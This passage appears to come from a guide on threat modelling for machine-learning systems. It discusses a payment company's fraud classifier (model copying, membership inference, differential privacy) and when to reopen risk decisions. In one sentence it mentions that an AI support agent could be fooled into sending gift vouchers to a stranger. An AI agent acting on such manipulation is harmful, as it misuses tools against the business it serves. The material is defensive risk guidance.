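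**Model copying.** The company stops sending scores to shops, which slows copying but does not prevent it. It accepts the remaining risk because its evasion tests already assumed an attacker who knows the model well. If they had not, it would have to repeat them with a tester who has the model's weights.

The company can accept the risk of membership inference for a model trained on ordinary card payments, but not for one trained only on, say, payments to addiction clinics. It should not use the second model without differential privacy that it has tested.

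### What should reopen the decision

Each of these decisions depends on an assumption. The shop accepted some risk from its refund tool because refunds go only to the card that paid. If it later introduces gift vouchers, a fooled agent can send them to a stranger. The payment company accepted the risk of copying because shops see no scores, which would no longer be true if a salesperson offered scores to the largest customers. Writing the assumption next to the decision can help people planning such changes notice the conflict.

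The Dutch practitioners rarely reassessed their threat models, partly because nothing prompted them. None of their organisations used the software release process to prompt a reassessment, though some saw that they could. The shop could start with the file where its developers keep the agent's tools. The release process would reject any change to that file until the threat model has a newer date. The same rule can cover new document sources, kinds of memory and language model versions.

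The classifier changes every week, so a full review each time would soon become a formality. For routine retraining, the team can rely on the automatic tests alone. The team should meet again when there is a new data source, a new input to the model or an unexplained jump in reported fraud.

The company should also reopen any decision that relies on a control if a published attack defeats that control, even if the company's own tests still pass. When a new edition of an overlay comes out, the company should do a shorter review of the changed entries. If losses exceed the agreed limit, it should reopen the decision at once and, for the support agent, switch off the refund tool until the team has met.
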